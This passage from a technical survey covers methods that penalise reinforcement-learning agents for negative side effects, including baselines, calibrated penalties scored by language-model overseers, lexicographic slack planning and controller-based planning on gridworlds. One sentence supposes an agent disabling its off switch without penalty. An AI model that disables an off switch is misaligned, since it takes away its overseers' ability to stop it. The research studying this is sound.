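The inaction baseline breaks the Markov property more thoroughly. Suppose the rescued vase is standing beside the belt and the agent does nothing. If the vase would still be on the belt by default, the deviation is small. Ten steps later, the vase would have broken by default, so the deviation is larger even though the actual state and the action are the same. In a deterministic world with a fixed start, adding the time step to the state restores the Markov property. If the default course of events is random, the state must also include the whole baseline state. The 450-state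 driving grid would then grow to as many as 450², or 202,500, pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues make this dependence explicit in 2020 by writing their bonus as a function of two states, $r_{\text{aux}}(s_T, s'_T)$.

The 25% rule for puddles depends on the car's own past actions, whereas the inaction baseline is the same whatever the agent does. Learning which sequences of actions are harmful is therefore a different problem from tracking a baseline, though neither penalty is a function of the current state and action alone. SafeLife's side-effect score also compares the outcome with a separate course of inaction, so its agents can train on a Markovian penalty even though the score measures a harm that isn't Markovian.

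A Markovian penalty of this kind can also miss a Markovian harm, such as a car splashing a pedestrian. If the state records only position, speed, puddles and pedestrians, later states don't show that the splash happened. The car can still reach the same places as if the road had been dry, so neither relative reachability nor the future-task bonus distinguishes a splash from a clean drive. Both are better suited to box pushing, where the state records damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues use an adapted form of relative reachability as a comparison method in that domain.

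### Harmless and beneficial changes

One objection to penalizing departures from a baseline is that most changes are harmless and some are good. *Be Considerate* quotes Amodei and colleagues: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." For example, a robot that waters the plants on its way across the room departs from any baseline in which they wilt, even though the change is good.

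One reply is that the task reward protects the changes the designer wants. This works for the omelette but not for the plants, which the designer never mentioned. If the penalty counts only decreases, the agent can create new possibilities without penalty, but in the off-switch gridworld it could also disable the switch without penalty. The considerate reward comes closest to meeting the objection, because a change matters only if it affects somebody. But the designer must then know what people value, which is close to the knowledge these methods were meant to do without.

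*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* defends this caution. If the designer can correct the reward later, missing a chance to help does little harm, whereas an irreversible mistake may make the correction useless. This seems right for a robot that its owner supervises and adjusts, but is less convincing when the agent gets only one chance to act or when the default course of events is bad.

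Even someone who accepts some caution needs to know how much, and neither the gridworld experiments nor SafeLife gives a way to choose the weight without measuring the harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it during deployment. They replace AUP's Q-functions with arbitrary scores $q_i$, which may come from smaller language models that review each proposed action. The agent picks the action that maximises

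$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \bigl|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\bigr|,$$

where $U$ is its own estimate of the action's usefulness and $a_0$ is a safe default action. After each step it observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

This resembles the update of a Lagrange multiplier, with a target loss rate $\alpha$ in place of the cost limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09 and a safe step lowers it by 0.01, so nine safe steps cancel one violation. If the agent's changes do no harm, the weight falls and the agent gets more freedom.

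Overman and Bayati prove that after $t+1$ steps the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1},$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. The proof assumes that the default never causes a loss and that the scores distinguish every other action from it. With $\bar\lambda = 1$, $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\eta = 0.1$ and a target of 5%, the bound is 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000. It needs no assumption about how situations arise.

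They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with annotations of unethical actions. Five overseers, all instances of a smaller language model, scored each action for matters such as harm and honesty. These are the averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game:

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
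| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates stay near their targets, and at 15% the agent loses no reward, although rewards vary too much between runs for small differences to be meaningful. In a separate experiment with a coding agent, the rate of bad outcomes also stays close to the targets.

Calibration only partly answers the objection, because it sets the overall level of caution but the penalty still treats good and bad departures alike. If an overseer gives the default action a 6, an action it scores 9 incurs the same penalty as one it scores 3. One harmful habit can therefore increase the penalty for every useful change. Overman and Bayati also note that the method limits a long-run rate, which makes it a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes.

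The method also needs a loss after every step, so someone or something has to recognise harm when it occurs. In the MACHIAVELLI experiments, a language model counted violations from a fixed list of categories, and the same counts determined the default action. The approach was first developed to avoid listing harms, but it again relies on such a list to set its weight.

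## A learned penalty with a slack, tested on box pushing and driving

People can often recognise a harm that nobody listed in advance, so *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) teaches an agent a penalty after deployment. The agent collects feedback on its actions' side effects, fits a model that predicts the penalty for each action in each state, and replans with the lexicographic method, which puts the task ahead of side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues extended the method in 2022, and *Mitigating Negative Side Effects* (Srivastava, 2023) calls it the previous best.

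The new plan uses the same states, actions and transition probabilities as the old one and adds only a second reward function, $R_N(s,a)$, for the learned penalty. Because the task reward stays separate, an error in the penalty cannot corrupt the agent's existing information about its task.

### The two benchmarks

Saisubramanian and colleagues test the method on two kinds of 15 × 15 grid, with five instances of each. In box pushing, the agent must push a box to a goal as quickly as possible, but pushing it over some parts of the floor damages them. The motivating example is a rug that the box dirties. In driving, a car travels to a goal past puddles and pedestrians. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein adapted the driving grid from puddle world, an older test problem, in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020).

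| | Box pushing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position, whether the agent is pushing the box, surface type | Position, speed, puddle, pedestrian nearby |
| Cost of a move | 1 | 1 at high speed, 2 at low speed |
| Mild side effect (penalty 5) | Pushing the box over surface 2 | Driving fast through a puddle with nobody near |
| Severe side effect (penalty 10) | Pushing the box over surface 1 | Driving fast through a puddle with pedestrians near |
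| What differs between instances | Starting place of the box, harmful surfaces | Start, goal, puddles, pedestrians |
| State features in the penalty model | Pushing, surface type | Speed, puddle, pedestrian |

The car can avoid a splash by slowing down for one square, which adds 1 to the cost of its trip, but the box-pushing agent has to take a detour to avoid harm. Suppose the goal is ten squares to the east and a three-square-wide strip of surface 1 lies across the direct path. Pushing the box straight ahead takes 10 units of time and incurs a penalty of 30. If the strip ends two rows to the north, going around it takes 14 units and incurs no penalty.

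The last row of the table shows why the learning problem is much easier than the size of the grids suggests. The penalty model uses exactly the features that determine the penalty, which don't include position and have at most six combinations in box pushing and eight in driving. Once the agent has learned that driving fast through a puddle near pedestrians is bad, it can predict the penalty for every such square, including those on grids it has never seen. These benchmarks therefore test the feedback and the planning more than the ability to generalise.

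### Feedback and its biases

Random queries are the most informative form of human feedback and the least realistic. The agent picks a state and an action at random, and a person gives the exact penalty. Few people could assign consistent penalties to isolated actions, so in the other forms of human feedback, people indicate only which actions are acceptable. The agent records a penalty of 0 for an acceptable action and a fixed penalty $k$ for an unacceptable one. In the experiments, $k$ is 10, the largest penalty in the problem.

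With approval, the agent again picks a state and an action at random, and the person approves or disapproves. A strict person disapproves of every side effect, while a lenient one disapproves only of severe ones. With corrections, the agent carries out its original plan while the person watches. If the person sees an unacceptable action, they stop the agent and prescribe a different one, and the agent assumes that all actions except the prescribed one are unacceptable in that state. If the person doesn't intervene, the agent treats its own action as acceptable.

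With demonstrations, the person performs the whole task a limited number of times, and the agent compares each step with its own original plan. Where the two differ, the agent assumes that its own choice causes a side effect. It uses the demonstrations only to learn about penalties, not to imitate the person.

An agent can also explore without human feedback. It tries actions and receives the exact penalty after each one, much as agents do in Safety Gym. Saisubramanian and colleagues compare three strategies, in which the agent takes a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time and otherwise follows its original plan.

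Suppose the car is about to cross a puddle with nobody near. It plans to drive ahead fast, whereas a person would drive ahead slowly. Turning left slowly would be as harmless as driving ahead slowly. The table shows the penalties the agent would record for these actions under each form of feedback if it received feedback on all of them.

| Feedback | Ahead, fast | Ahead, slowly | Left, slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
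| Random queries | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict approval | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrections | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Demonstrations | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Exploration | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Random queries and exploration give the true penalties. Strict approval gives a mild splash the same penalty as a severe one, and lenient approval gives it none. Corrections and demonstrations also overstate the penalty for the mild splash, and they wrongly penalize the harmless left turn, because they show only one of several acceptable actions.

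The samples also come from different parts of the grid. Random queries and approval sample from all of it, while corrections come only from the agent's own route and demonstrations only from the person's. A demonstration therefore gives the agent no information about streets the person never used. Exploration had the narrowest coverage because the agent stays near its original route, but this does little harm, since the states near that route are often the ones that matter for the task.

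Approving isolated actions is difficult because people can't tell from a single action what the agent is trying to do. Corrections require constant supervision, and demonstrations are easier to give. Exploration needs no supervisor but would be dangerous in traffic, so Saisubramanian and colleagues assume a simulator that supplies the penalty. However, a designer who can program that penalty into the simulator already knows about the harm.

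These experiments use an oracle in place of a person. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that real people respond slowly and may give inaccurate feedback. They leave combining several kinds of feedback to future work. Later methods let the agent choose among these kinds.

### Fitting the penalty model

The agent generalises from its samples with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. A randomised search picks the forest's settings. It divides the data into three parts and tests each candidate on each part after training on the other two, then keeps the settings with the smallest mean squared error. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that any other regression method would also work.

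A model that minimises squared error predicts roughly the average label for each combination of features, so it can dilute occasional errors in the labels. Suppose one in five samples of slow driving through a puddle has a false penalty of 10, because a correction happened to prescribe another harmless action. The forest then predicts a penalty of about 2 for driving slowly and 10 for driving fast, and the car still slows down. Averaging can't remove an error that all the labels share, such as the penalty of 10 that strict approval gives to every mild splash.

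### Planning within the slack

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) introduced the planner in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. They designed it for a car that can drive itself only on some roads. A tired driver wants to use those roads whatever the delay, while a rested driver wants a fast trip and will accept a small delay to drive less. Their model lets the order of the objectives depend on the state, but Saisubramanian and colleagues use one order throughout.

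The planner first solves the task alone. Let $Q_1(s,a)$ be the expected discounted task reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts optimally for the task. For a total slack $\delta$, the planner keeps only the actions

$$A_2(s) = \Bigl\{a : \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le \eta \Bigr\}, \qquad \eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta,$$

and removes the rest. It then minimises the predicted penalty using the actions that remain.

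With a discount factor of 0.95 and a slack of 3, each decision may lose at most $0.05 \times 3 = 0.15$. In the worst case the agent loses that amount at every step, and the total is

$$0.15 \times (1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \cdots) = \frac{0.15}{0.05} = 3.$$

The agent therefore cannot exceed the slack, whichever remaining action it chooses. The rule is also easy to apply because the planner can check each state separately.

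The rule that provides this guarantee also prevents the agent from saving up slack for one important decision. In the driving example, the car has three routes of 10, 12 and 15 steps, with penalties of 10, 5 and 0 and discounted task costs of about 8.03, 9.19 and 10.73. The longest route, which splashes no one, costs 2.71 more than the shortest, so a slack of 3 is enough to avoid all harm. But the car loses the whole 2.71 in a single decision at the fork, where the rule allows a loss of only 0.15. The planner therefore removes both safer routes, and the car splashes the pedestrians while using none of its slack. Keeping even the middle route, which loses 1.17, would require a slack above 23, which is more than the total cost of 20 for driving around forever.

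Miura, Wray and Zilberstein report in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that plans made with such local limits can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. In the example, the car would take the short route even if its penalty were 10,000. Their algorithm avoids this problem by limiting the total task cost. It finds the lowest possible task cost, adds the slack to set the limit, and then minimises side effects within that limit. This is a CMDP with the roles reversed, since the limit applies to the task and the objective is to reduce side effects.

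The exact answer may require randomising, as in other CMDPs. A user may prefer a policy that never randomises, perhaps because it is easier to interpret, but finding one is NP-hard, and no efficient general algorithm is known. The local rule avoids both complications, which partly explains its appeal.

The difference can be small in practice. Miura and colleagues compared the two approaches on tasks including search and rescue and racing. In search and rescue, the local method's results jumped abruptly as the slack changed, while the exact method gave finer trade-offs between time and fuel. On two of the three racetracks, the local method's results fluctuated more but were otherwise similar. However, Miura and colleagues let the local method lose as much at each decision as the exact method could lose in total, which is twenty times what the $(1-\gamma)$ rule allows at a discount factor of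 0.95.

Researchers have also applied planners with a slack to groups of agents. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) uses a lexicographic form of Q-learning to reduce side effects that arise when agents interact.

### How much slack to allow

Too little slack leaves no room to avoid harm, and too much can let the agent neglect its task. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest slack with which the agent can avoid side effects altogether. It takes the following steps:

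1. Find the best expected task reward from the starting state.
2. Disable every action that causes a side effect.
3. Find the best expected task reward again, using only the remaining actions.
4. Return the absolute difference between the two, or infinity if the task has no solution without the disabled actions.

Suppose the car's fastest trip consists of ten fast moves, two of them through separate puddles, and costs 10 without discounting. After the algorithm disables driving fast through puddles, the lowest-cost trip slows down at both puddles and costs 12, so the estimated slack is 2. Driving around a puddle would add two moves, which costs more than slowing down to go through it.

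The result is the true minimum only if the algorithm has an accurate model of which actions cause side effects and solves both problems exactly. If a learned model misses one of the two puddles, the algorithm returns a slack of 1. If the model wrongly predicts harm on dry roads, the estimate is too high. The user sets the slack when the algorithm returns infinity or a larger loss than the user will accept.

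The pruning rule is too strict for this estimate. If the agent loses the maximum $(1-\gamma)\delta$ at each of $T$ steps, its total loss is $(1-\gamma^T)\delta$, which is always less than $\delta$. On a 20-step trip with a discount factor of 0.95, it can use at most 64% of the slack. But the estimated slack is the smallest loss of any harmless plan that completes the task. So whenever the estimate is above zero, strictly applying the rule removes some action from every harmless plan, and the agent cannot avoid all side effects, although the slack was calculated to let it do so.

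Wray and colleagues note that a user can relax the bound in practice, and the 2022 experiments may have used a looser version. The method still caused side effects in simple box-pushing problems, and Srivastava nevertheless attributes these to how the method distributes slack.

The case for a slack also depends on whether users would accept slower service. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) reports surveys about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the wall and a self-driving car that drives fast through potholes or brakes hard. Each survey received 183 valid responses. Most respondents were willing to tolerate mild or moderate side effects, though they wanted as few as possible. They were also generally willing to accept somewhat worse task performance, especially a longer drive to avoid bumps, and to give the system feedback to help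 it. These answers support giving the agent some slack but don't establish how much, and people may be less patient on an actual journey than in a questionnaire.

### Results with avoidable and unavoidable harm

Saisubramanian and colleagues compare the learning agents with two agents at opposite extremes. One is given all the penalties and avoids every harmful action if it can. The other never learns about side effects and follows its original plan. All results are averages over 100 trials of planning and execution, with a discount factor of 0.95.

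When the harm was avoidable, corrections needed few samples because each one specified what the agent should do at a point on its own route where it would otherwise cause damage. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced side effects with 500 samples. A driving grid has 225 squares, two speeds and eight possible moves, which makes 3,600 state-action pairs. The 500 samples cover about a seventh of these pairs but average about 60 for each of the eight feature combinations in the penalty model.

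Lenient approval led to more harm because the agent never learned about mild side effects. Demonstrations reduced harm compared with no feedback but did not always minimise it, even when the agent received more of them. This is partly because demonstrations contain few examples of harmful actions. A person may also demonstrate a route that is longer than the slack allows, so the agent learns what is wrong with its own plan but may have no permitted alternative. All three exploration strategies worked with a reasonable number of episodes, and the amount of randomness made little difference.

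Saisubramanian and colleagues tested unavoidable harm only in box pushing, because the car in the driving problem can always avoid harm by slowing down. They placed the harmful surfaces so that every path to the goal crossed at least one. The estimated slack is then infinite, so they set it to 15% of the expected task cost. In problems with avoidable harm, the estimate was usually no more than 15% of that cost.

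Strict approval did worse here. It had worked well when the agent could avoid harm altogether, because the agent then didn't have to distinguish worse harms from milder ones. Suppose two paths of equal length lead to the goal. One crosses four squares of surface 2, for a true penalty of 20, and the other crosses three squares of surface 1, for a true penalty of 30. Strict approval gives every harmful square a penalty of 10, so the agent compares 40 with 30 and picks the more damaging path. With lenient approval, it would compare 0 with 30 and pick the less damaging one.

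Demonstrations caught up with the other methods in this setting, even though they use the same fixed penalty as strict approval. If the person always takes the least harmful path, the agent records no penalty along it, and the choice of path conveys the differences in severity that the labels leave out. Exploration performed as well as random queries.

### Results with less slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the effect of the slack by giving the agents between 40% and 100% of the estimated amount, after 7,000 human responses or 100 episodes of exploration. Side effects tended to decrease as the slack grew, and the task cost increased only slightly.

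If the estimated slack is usually within 15% of the task cost, an agent that respects it can't add more than that, so the small increase in task cost is less impressive than it sounds. The estimate would be much higher in a building where the only path without side effects went through another wing, and the agent would then either take much longer or cause harm. The decrease in side effects is more informative because it shows that the agents used some of the additional slack.

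The penalty can also fall in steps as the slack grows. Suppose the car has to cross two puddles, one with pedestrians nearby and one without, and a full slack of 2 lets it slow down for both. If the planner can use the slack freely and there is no discount, half of it is enough for one puddle. The car then slows down at the puddle near the pedestrians, and the penalty falls from 15 to 5. With 40% of the slack, or 0.8, it can't slow down for either puddle, so the penalty stays at 15 unless the car randomises.

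### The comparison with relative reachability

Saisubramanian and colleagues also wanted to compare their method with relative reachability, which penalises an agent for losing access to states it could have reached. They could not do so directly because relative reachability requires knowledge that their agent lacks, and because the side effects in these problems are irreversible, so the baseline state is always unreachable.

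Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore changed how the deviation is measured. The adapted agent still maximises the task reward minus $\beta$ times the deviation, but the deviation is now the predicted side effect of an action compared with doing nothing in the same state. The agent makes these predictions with a model it learned from random queries. They tried values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training.

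The adapted agent did poorly no matter how many queries it made. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better and sometimes did nearly as well as the agent that knew all the penalties.

An imperfect penalty model is at most a partial explanation. The lexicographic agent that learned from random queries did well. If doing nothing is harmless, the deviation for a mild splash equals its predicted penalty, which should be about 5. With a weight of 0.8, driving fast through the puddle then has a cost of $1 + 0.8 \times 5 = 5$, compared with 2 for driving slowly. The adapted agent should therefore slow down at every puddle whose penalty it predicts correctly, even with no slack.

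Whatever the reason, the comparison is weak evidence against relative reachability. The adapted agent no longer measures which states remain reachable, and it differs from the lexicographic agent mainly in using a weight instead of a slack. Its good results with a perfect model suggest that a weighted penalty can solve these problems when the predictions are accurate.

### When the state leaves out the cause

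In the experiments described so far, the agent has all the information that determines the penalty. A designer who had overlooked the effect of pushing a box over a rug would have little reason to include the rug in the state. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore repeated the tests without the surface type in box pushing and without puddles and pedestrians in driving. The only state feature left to the penalty model was whether the agent was pushing the box in the first domain and the car's speed in the second. The agents were worse at avoiding side effects in these tests.

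The way the forest averages its labels helps explain this. Suppose one in ten of the sampled fast moves splashes a pedestrian and another one in ten goes through a puddle with nobody near. The average penalty is $0.1 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.5$, and the model predicts 1.5 for every fast move, whether on a dry road or through a puddle. Slowing down then lowers the predicted penalty equally in both places, so the car may use all its slack to slow down on dry roads.

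In box pushing the result is worse. Every push has the same predicted penalty, so the agent can reduce the total only by pushing the box over fewer squares. It therefore returns to the shortest path, which may cross the rug. More feedback doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the average more precise.

### Changing the environment instead

An agent with this limitation needs help other than feedback, and so does one that has to push its box across a floor covered entirely in rugs. The 2022 paper proposes that the user change the surroundings, which it calls environment shaping. The agent plans its task and shows the user a few sample trips. The user estimates the harm $R_N(\pi, E)$ that the agent's policy $\pi$ causes in the environment $E$ and looks for the modification $\omega$ with the highest utility,

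$$U_\pi(\omega) = R_N(\pi, E) - R_N(\pi, E_\omega) - C(E,\omega),$$

where $E_\omega$ is the modified environment and $C$ is the cost of the change. The agent then plans again. If it can no longer finish within its slack, the user tries another modification.

Suppose the box crosses three squares of a rug that covers six, at a penalty of 5 per square. Removing the rug avoids the penalty of 15 but costs 0.4 for each of the six squares, so its utility is $15 - 2.4 = 12.6$. Covering the rug with a protective sheet prevents the same damage and costs 0.2 per square, so its utility is $15 - 1.2 = 13.8$, and the user chooses the sheet.

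Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this on modified versions of both domains. In box pushing, the user had 24 possible changes to choose from, and the agent had no slack. After seeing at most five sample trips, the user could find a change that prevented the side effects, even when the agent could not have avoided them itself. In driving, potholes replaced the puddles on a 25 × 15 grid, and the user could fill them or lower the speed limit. With a slack of 25%, checking all the changes eliminated the side effects after ten sample trips. Checking only four diverse changes reduced them but did not eliminate them.

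Learning from feedback failed in both tests, but the conditions made failure likely. The agent's state lacked the relevant features, and in box pushing the agent had no slack to take a longer path. The tests show that shaping works under those conditions, but they don't show that it would outperform learning from feedback if the agent had a richer state and more time.

Shaping also requires more from the user, who must predict what the agent will do and have the control and skills needed to change its surroundings. A permanent change may interfere with other tasks or robots. But shaping can be easier when the agent's model leaves out a detail, even though the omission makes learning difficult. If the model ignores the surface of the floor, a protective sheet can't change the agent's route, so the user knows in advance that the box will still arrive on time.

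## Finite state controllers compared with the lexicographic method

Controller-assisted safe planning (CASP), which Srivastava and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns about side effects from whole trips instead of single actions. Each training trip carries a label such as harmless, mild or severe. The agent fits a small finite state controller that predicts the label, then uses a linear program to look for a plan that keeps the predicted harm below a limit. Srivastava and colleagues' comparison with the lexicographic method included side effects that depend on a single state and action, the kind the lexicographic method was designed for. The lexicographic method prevented almost none of them, although it had worked well on similar grids a year earlier.

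### From a trip to a category

A finite state controller predicts the label. It has a fixed number of nodes, is in one node at a time and moves between them based on what it reads. At each step it reads a few true-or-false statements, produced by a labelling function $L(s,a,s')$, rather than the agent's full state. The driving problem has four: the car is in a puddle with pedestrians nearby, it is in a puddle with nobody nearby, it is driving fast, and it has reached its goal. None of these includes the car's position, so whatever the controller learns on one street applies to all the others.

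Let $\sigma$ be the set of answers for one step. On reading $\sigma$ in node $u$, the controller moves to node $u'$ with probability $\kappa(u' \mid u,\sigma)$. At the end of the trip it enters a terminal node $u_\perp$ and outputs category $c$ with probability $\omega(c \mid u,\sigma)$, where $u$ is the node it has just left. Until then it outputs a blank. (If the harm is Markovian, the controller can output a category after every step.)

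Suppose a trip counts as severe if the car ever drives fast through a puddle beside pedestrians. A finite state controller can apply this rule with four nodes: a start node, "no splash yet", "has splashed someone" and a terminal node. The controller moves from "no splash yet" to "has splashed someone" when it reads "puddle with pedestrians" and "fast" together, and it never moves back. If it reaches the terminal node from "has splashed someone", it outputs "severe".

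The rule that allows fast driving through empty puddles for up to 25% of a trip is harder to track. Tracking it exactly on trips of up to 40 steps requires a tally with 158 values, and no controller of fixed size can do so on trips of every length. A small controller can only approximate the tally, but it keeps the planning problem small. The driving grid has 450 states, so a seven-node controller gives 3,150 combinations of state and node, while the exact tally gives 71,100 combinations of state and tally value.

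The designer has to supply the labelling function, which requires less knowledge than writing down the rule, since a designer can list "puddle" as a feature without knowing how many puddles are too many. But a designer who never thought of puddles would not list them. The function also takes only the agent's state and action as input, so a controller can add memory of the past but cannot recover present facts that the state leaves out.

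### Fitting the controller

The training trips come from an agent that mostly follows its original plan and sometimes takes a random action. The agent sees only the observations and the final category, not which node the controller is in at each step, so it can't estimate the probabilities by counting. Srivastava and colleagues instead use expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. The method starts from random probabilities and repeats two steps.

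First, it computes how likely the controller was to be in each node at each moment, given the whole trip and its label. A forward pass accumulates the evidence from earlier observations, and a backward pass accumulates the evidence from later ones and from the label. Second, it treats these likelihoods as fractional counts and re-estimates the probabilities:

$$\kappa(n \mid m,\sigma) = \frac{\text{expected number of moves from } m \text{ to } n \text{ on reading } \sigma}{\text{expected number of times the controller reads } \sigma \text{ in } m}.$$

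If the controller reads "fast, empty puddle" in node 1 an expected 20 times over all training trips, and moves to node 2 on 15 of those times, the new probability of that move is 0.75. The output probabilities are calculated in the same way. The computation per repetition grows with the number of trips, their length and the square of the number of nodes.

The table shows the percentage of test trips that controllers of different sizes classified correctly. Box pushing had 75 training trips and 305 test trips, and driving had 300 training trips and 1,155 test trips.

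| Nodes | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 67.0 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Driving | 67.0 | 66.7 | 74.3 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 91.7 |

Srivastava and colleagues chose controllers with eight nodes for box pushing and seven for driving. The reported accuracies are probably slightly too high, because the algorithm in Srivastava's thesis fits each controller from ten random starting points and keeps the version that does best on the test trips, which are also used to measure its accuracy.

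An error rate near 10% may matter more in planning than on this test set, because a planner searches for plans that the controller labels harmless and can choose one that is mislabelled. The agent that produced the test trips was not looking for such mistakes.

### Planning with occupancy measures

CASP extends the linear program that solves an ordinary CMDP. The unknowns in that program are occupancy measures, the expected discounted counts of each action in each state. CASP keeps a separate count for each controller node, so $y(u,s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ while the controller is in node $u$.

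The agent solves

$$\max_{y \ge 0} \sum_{u,s,a} r(s,a)\,y(u,s,a)$$

subject to three sets of constraints. The first keeps the numbers consistent with each other:

$$\sum_a y(u',s',a) = b_0(u',s') + \gamma \sum_{u,s,a} T(s,a,s')\,\kappa\bigl(u' \mid u, L(s,a,s')\bigr)\,y(u,s,a).$$

The agent acts in a given combination of node and state as often as it starts there, which happens with probability $b_0$, or arrives there. The product of $T$ and $\kappa$ is the probability that the world moves to $s'$ and the controller to $u'$.

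The second set limits each category of side effect $c$ to a tolerance $\alpha_c$:

$$\sum_{u,s,a} y(u,s,a) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\kappa\bigl(u_\perp \mid u, L(s,a,s')\bigr)\,\omega\bigl(c \mid u, L(s,a,s')\bigr) \le \alpha_c.$$

The left side adds up every way in which a trip can end with the controller giving it category $c$.

The third limits the loss on the task to the slack $\delta$:

$$\sum_s b_0(s)V^*(s) - \sum_{u,s,a} r(s,a)\,y(u,s,a) \le \delta,$$

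where $V^*$ is the best return the agent could earn by ignoring side effects. The solution gives the policy in the same way as for an ordinary CMDP, except that the agent has to keep the controller running as it drives, since the best action may depend on the node.

The discount also loosens the side-effect limit unless the tolerance is zero. A category that appears on step 40 counts only $0.99^{39} \approx 0.68$, so a tolerance of 0.1 permits side effects on about 15% of 40-step trips. A trip that never ends gets no category and would count as harmless, but the slack makes this a poor way to avoid the limit, because driving forever has a cost of 100.

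### Wrapping the box

In the 2023 version of box pushing, the agent can also wrap the box in a protective sheet at a cost of 5, after which pushing it over the rug does no damage. Picking up the box costs 2 and each move costs 1. Srivastava and colleagues first ran the methods on two grids, of 4 × 1 and 4 × 2 squares, with a slack of 5 and a tolerance of zero.

In a simplified version, the agent picks up the box and pushes it three squares across a rug to the goal, and no move slips. The table shows the cost of each action multiplied by its occupancy measure, with a discount factor of 0.99.

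| Action | Cost | Occupancy without wrapping | Occupancy with wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrap | 5 | 0 | 0.990 |
| First push | 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Second push | 1 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| Third push | 1 | 0.970 | 0.961 |
| Total cost | | 4.94 | 9.86 |

Wrapping raises the total by 4.92, which is within the slack of 5. CASP wraps the box because it checks only this total and can use nearly all the slack on one action.

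Srivastava and colleagues ran the lexicographic method with the slack divided among the states, so each decision may lose at most $(1-\gamma)\delta = 0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$. At the moment of wrapping, the remaining task costs 2.97 without the sheet and $5 + 0.99 \times 2.97 = 7.94$ with it. The loss of 4.97 is about a hundred times the allowance, so the planner removes the wrap action before it considers side effects. Keeping the action would require a slack of about 497, although pushing the box around forever at 1 per step has a total discounted cost of only 100.

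In the tiny-grid experiments, CASP caused no side effects, while the lexicographic method could not avoid them even with exact information about which actions did damage.

Box pushing may have a further problem, unrelated to slack. The published state includes the positions of the agent and the box, whether the agent is pushing, and the type of surface, but not whether the box is wrapped. The code may track wrapping in some other way. If it doesn't, pushing a wrapped box over the rug and pushing an unwrapped one are the same state-action pair. The lexicographic method then has to give them the same penalty, so wrapping has no benefit under that method with any amount of slack. The harm described as Markovian would then not be Markovian for the state the planner uses. CASP's controller could still record the wrapping in one of its nodes, but adding a true-or-false variable for it to the state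 would remove that part of CASP's advantage.

### Results when harm depends on one action

The main experiments use 15 × 15 grids on which each move has a 10% chance of sliding to a neighbouring square. The slack is a percentage of the original plan's cost. The results below show the share of 10,000 simulated trips that had a Markovian side effect when the tolerance is zero and all side effects are equally severe. CASP uses controllers with four nodes.

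| Method | Slack | Box pushing | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | – | 0.9700 | 1.0000 |
| Lexicographic, learned penalties | 15% | 0.9729 | 1.0000 |
| | 20% | 0.9720 | 1.0000 |
| | 25% | 0.9708 | 1.0000 |
| Lexicographic, perfect penalties | 15% | 0.9735 | 1.0000 |
| | 20% | 0.9715 | 1.0000 |
| | 25% | 0.9688 | 1.0000 |
| CASP | 15% | No solution | 0.0005 |
| | 20% | 0 | 0.0005 |
| | 25% | 0 | 0.0005 |

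The lexicographic method does no better than the plan that ignores side effects. In box pushing, it improves slightly with more slack, but chance could produce an improvement of about that size in 10,000 trips. Perfect knowledge of the penalties makes no difference, so the problem is in the planning, not the learning.

Driving is the cleaner of the two tests, because it has no wrap action and its state contains everything that determines a splash. Driving slowly through a puddle costs 2 instead of 1. A trip of 20 fast moves costs about 18.2 after discounting, so a slack of 25% is about 4.5, enough to slow down for four puddles. The lexicographic planner turns this slack into an allowance of 0.045 per decision. Slowing down once adds 1 to the cost, so the planner never does it.

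CASP splashed five times in 10,000 trips even though the tolerance was zero. The splashes may come from a small error in the controller or from the numerical precision of the solver.

CASP found no plan for box pushing at 15% slack. The simplest explanation is that the slack was smaller than the added cost of using the sheet. If the task costs 30, wrapping the box at the start adds $5 - 0.01 \times 30 = 4.7$. A slack of 15% allows only 4.5, while 20% allows 6, which is enough. When no plan is found, an agent with a strict limit has nothing to execute, whereas the lexicographic method always returns a plan, even if it is harmful.

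### Results when harm depends on the whole trip

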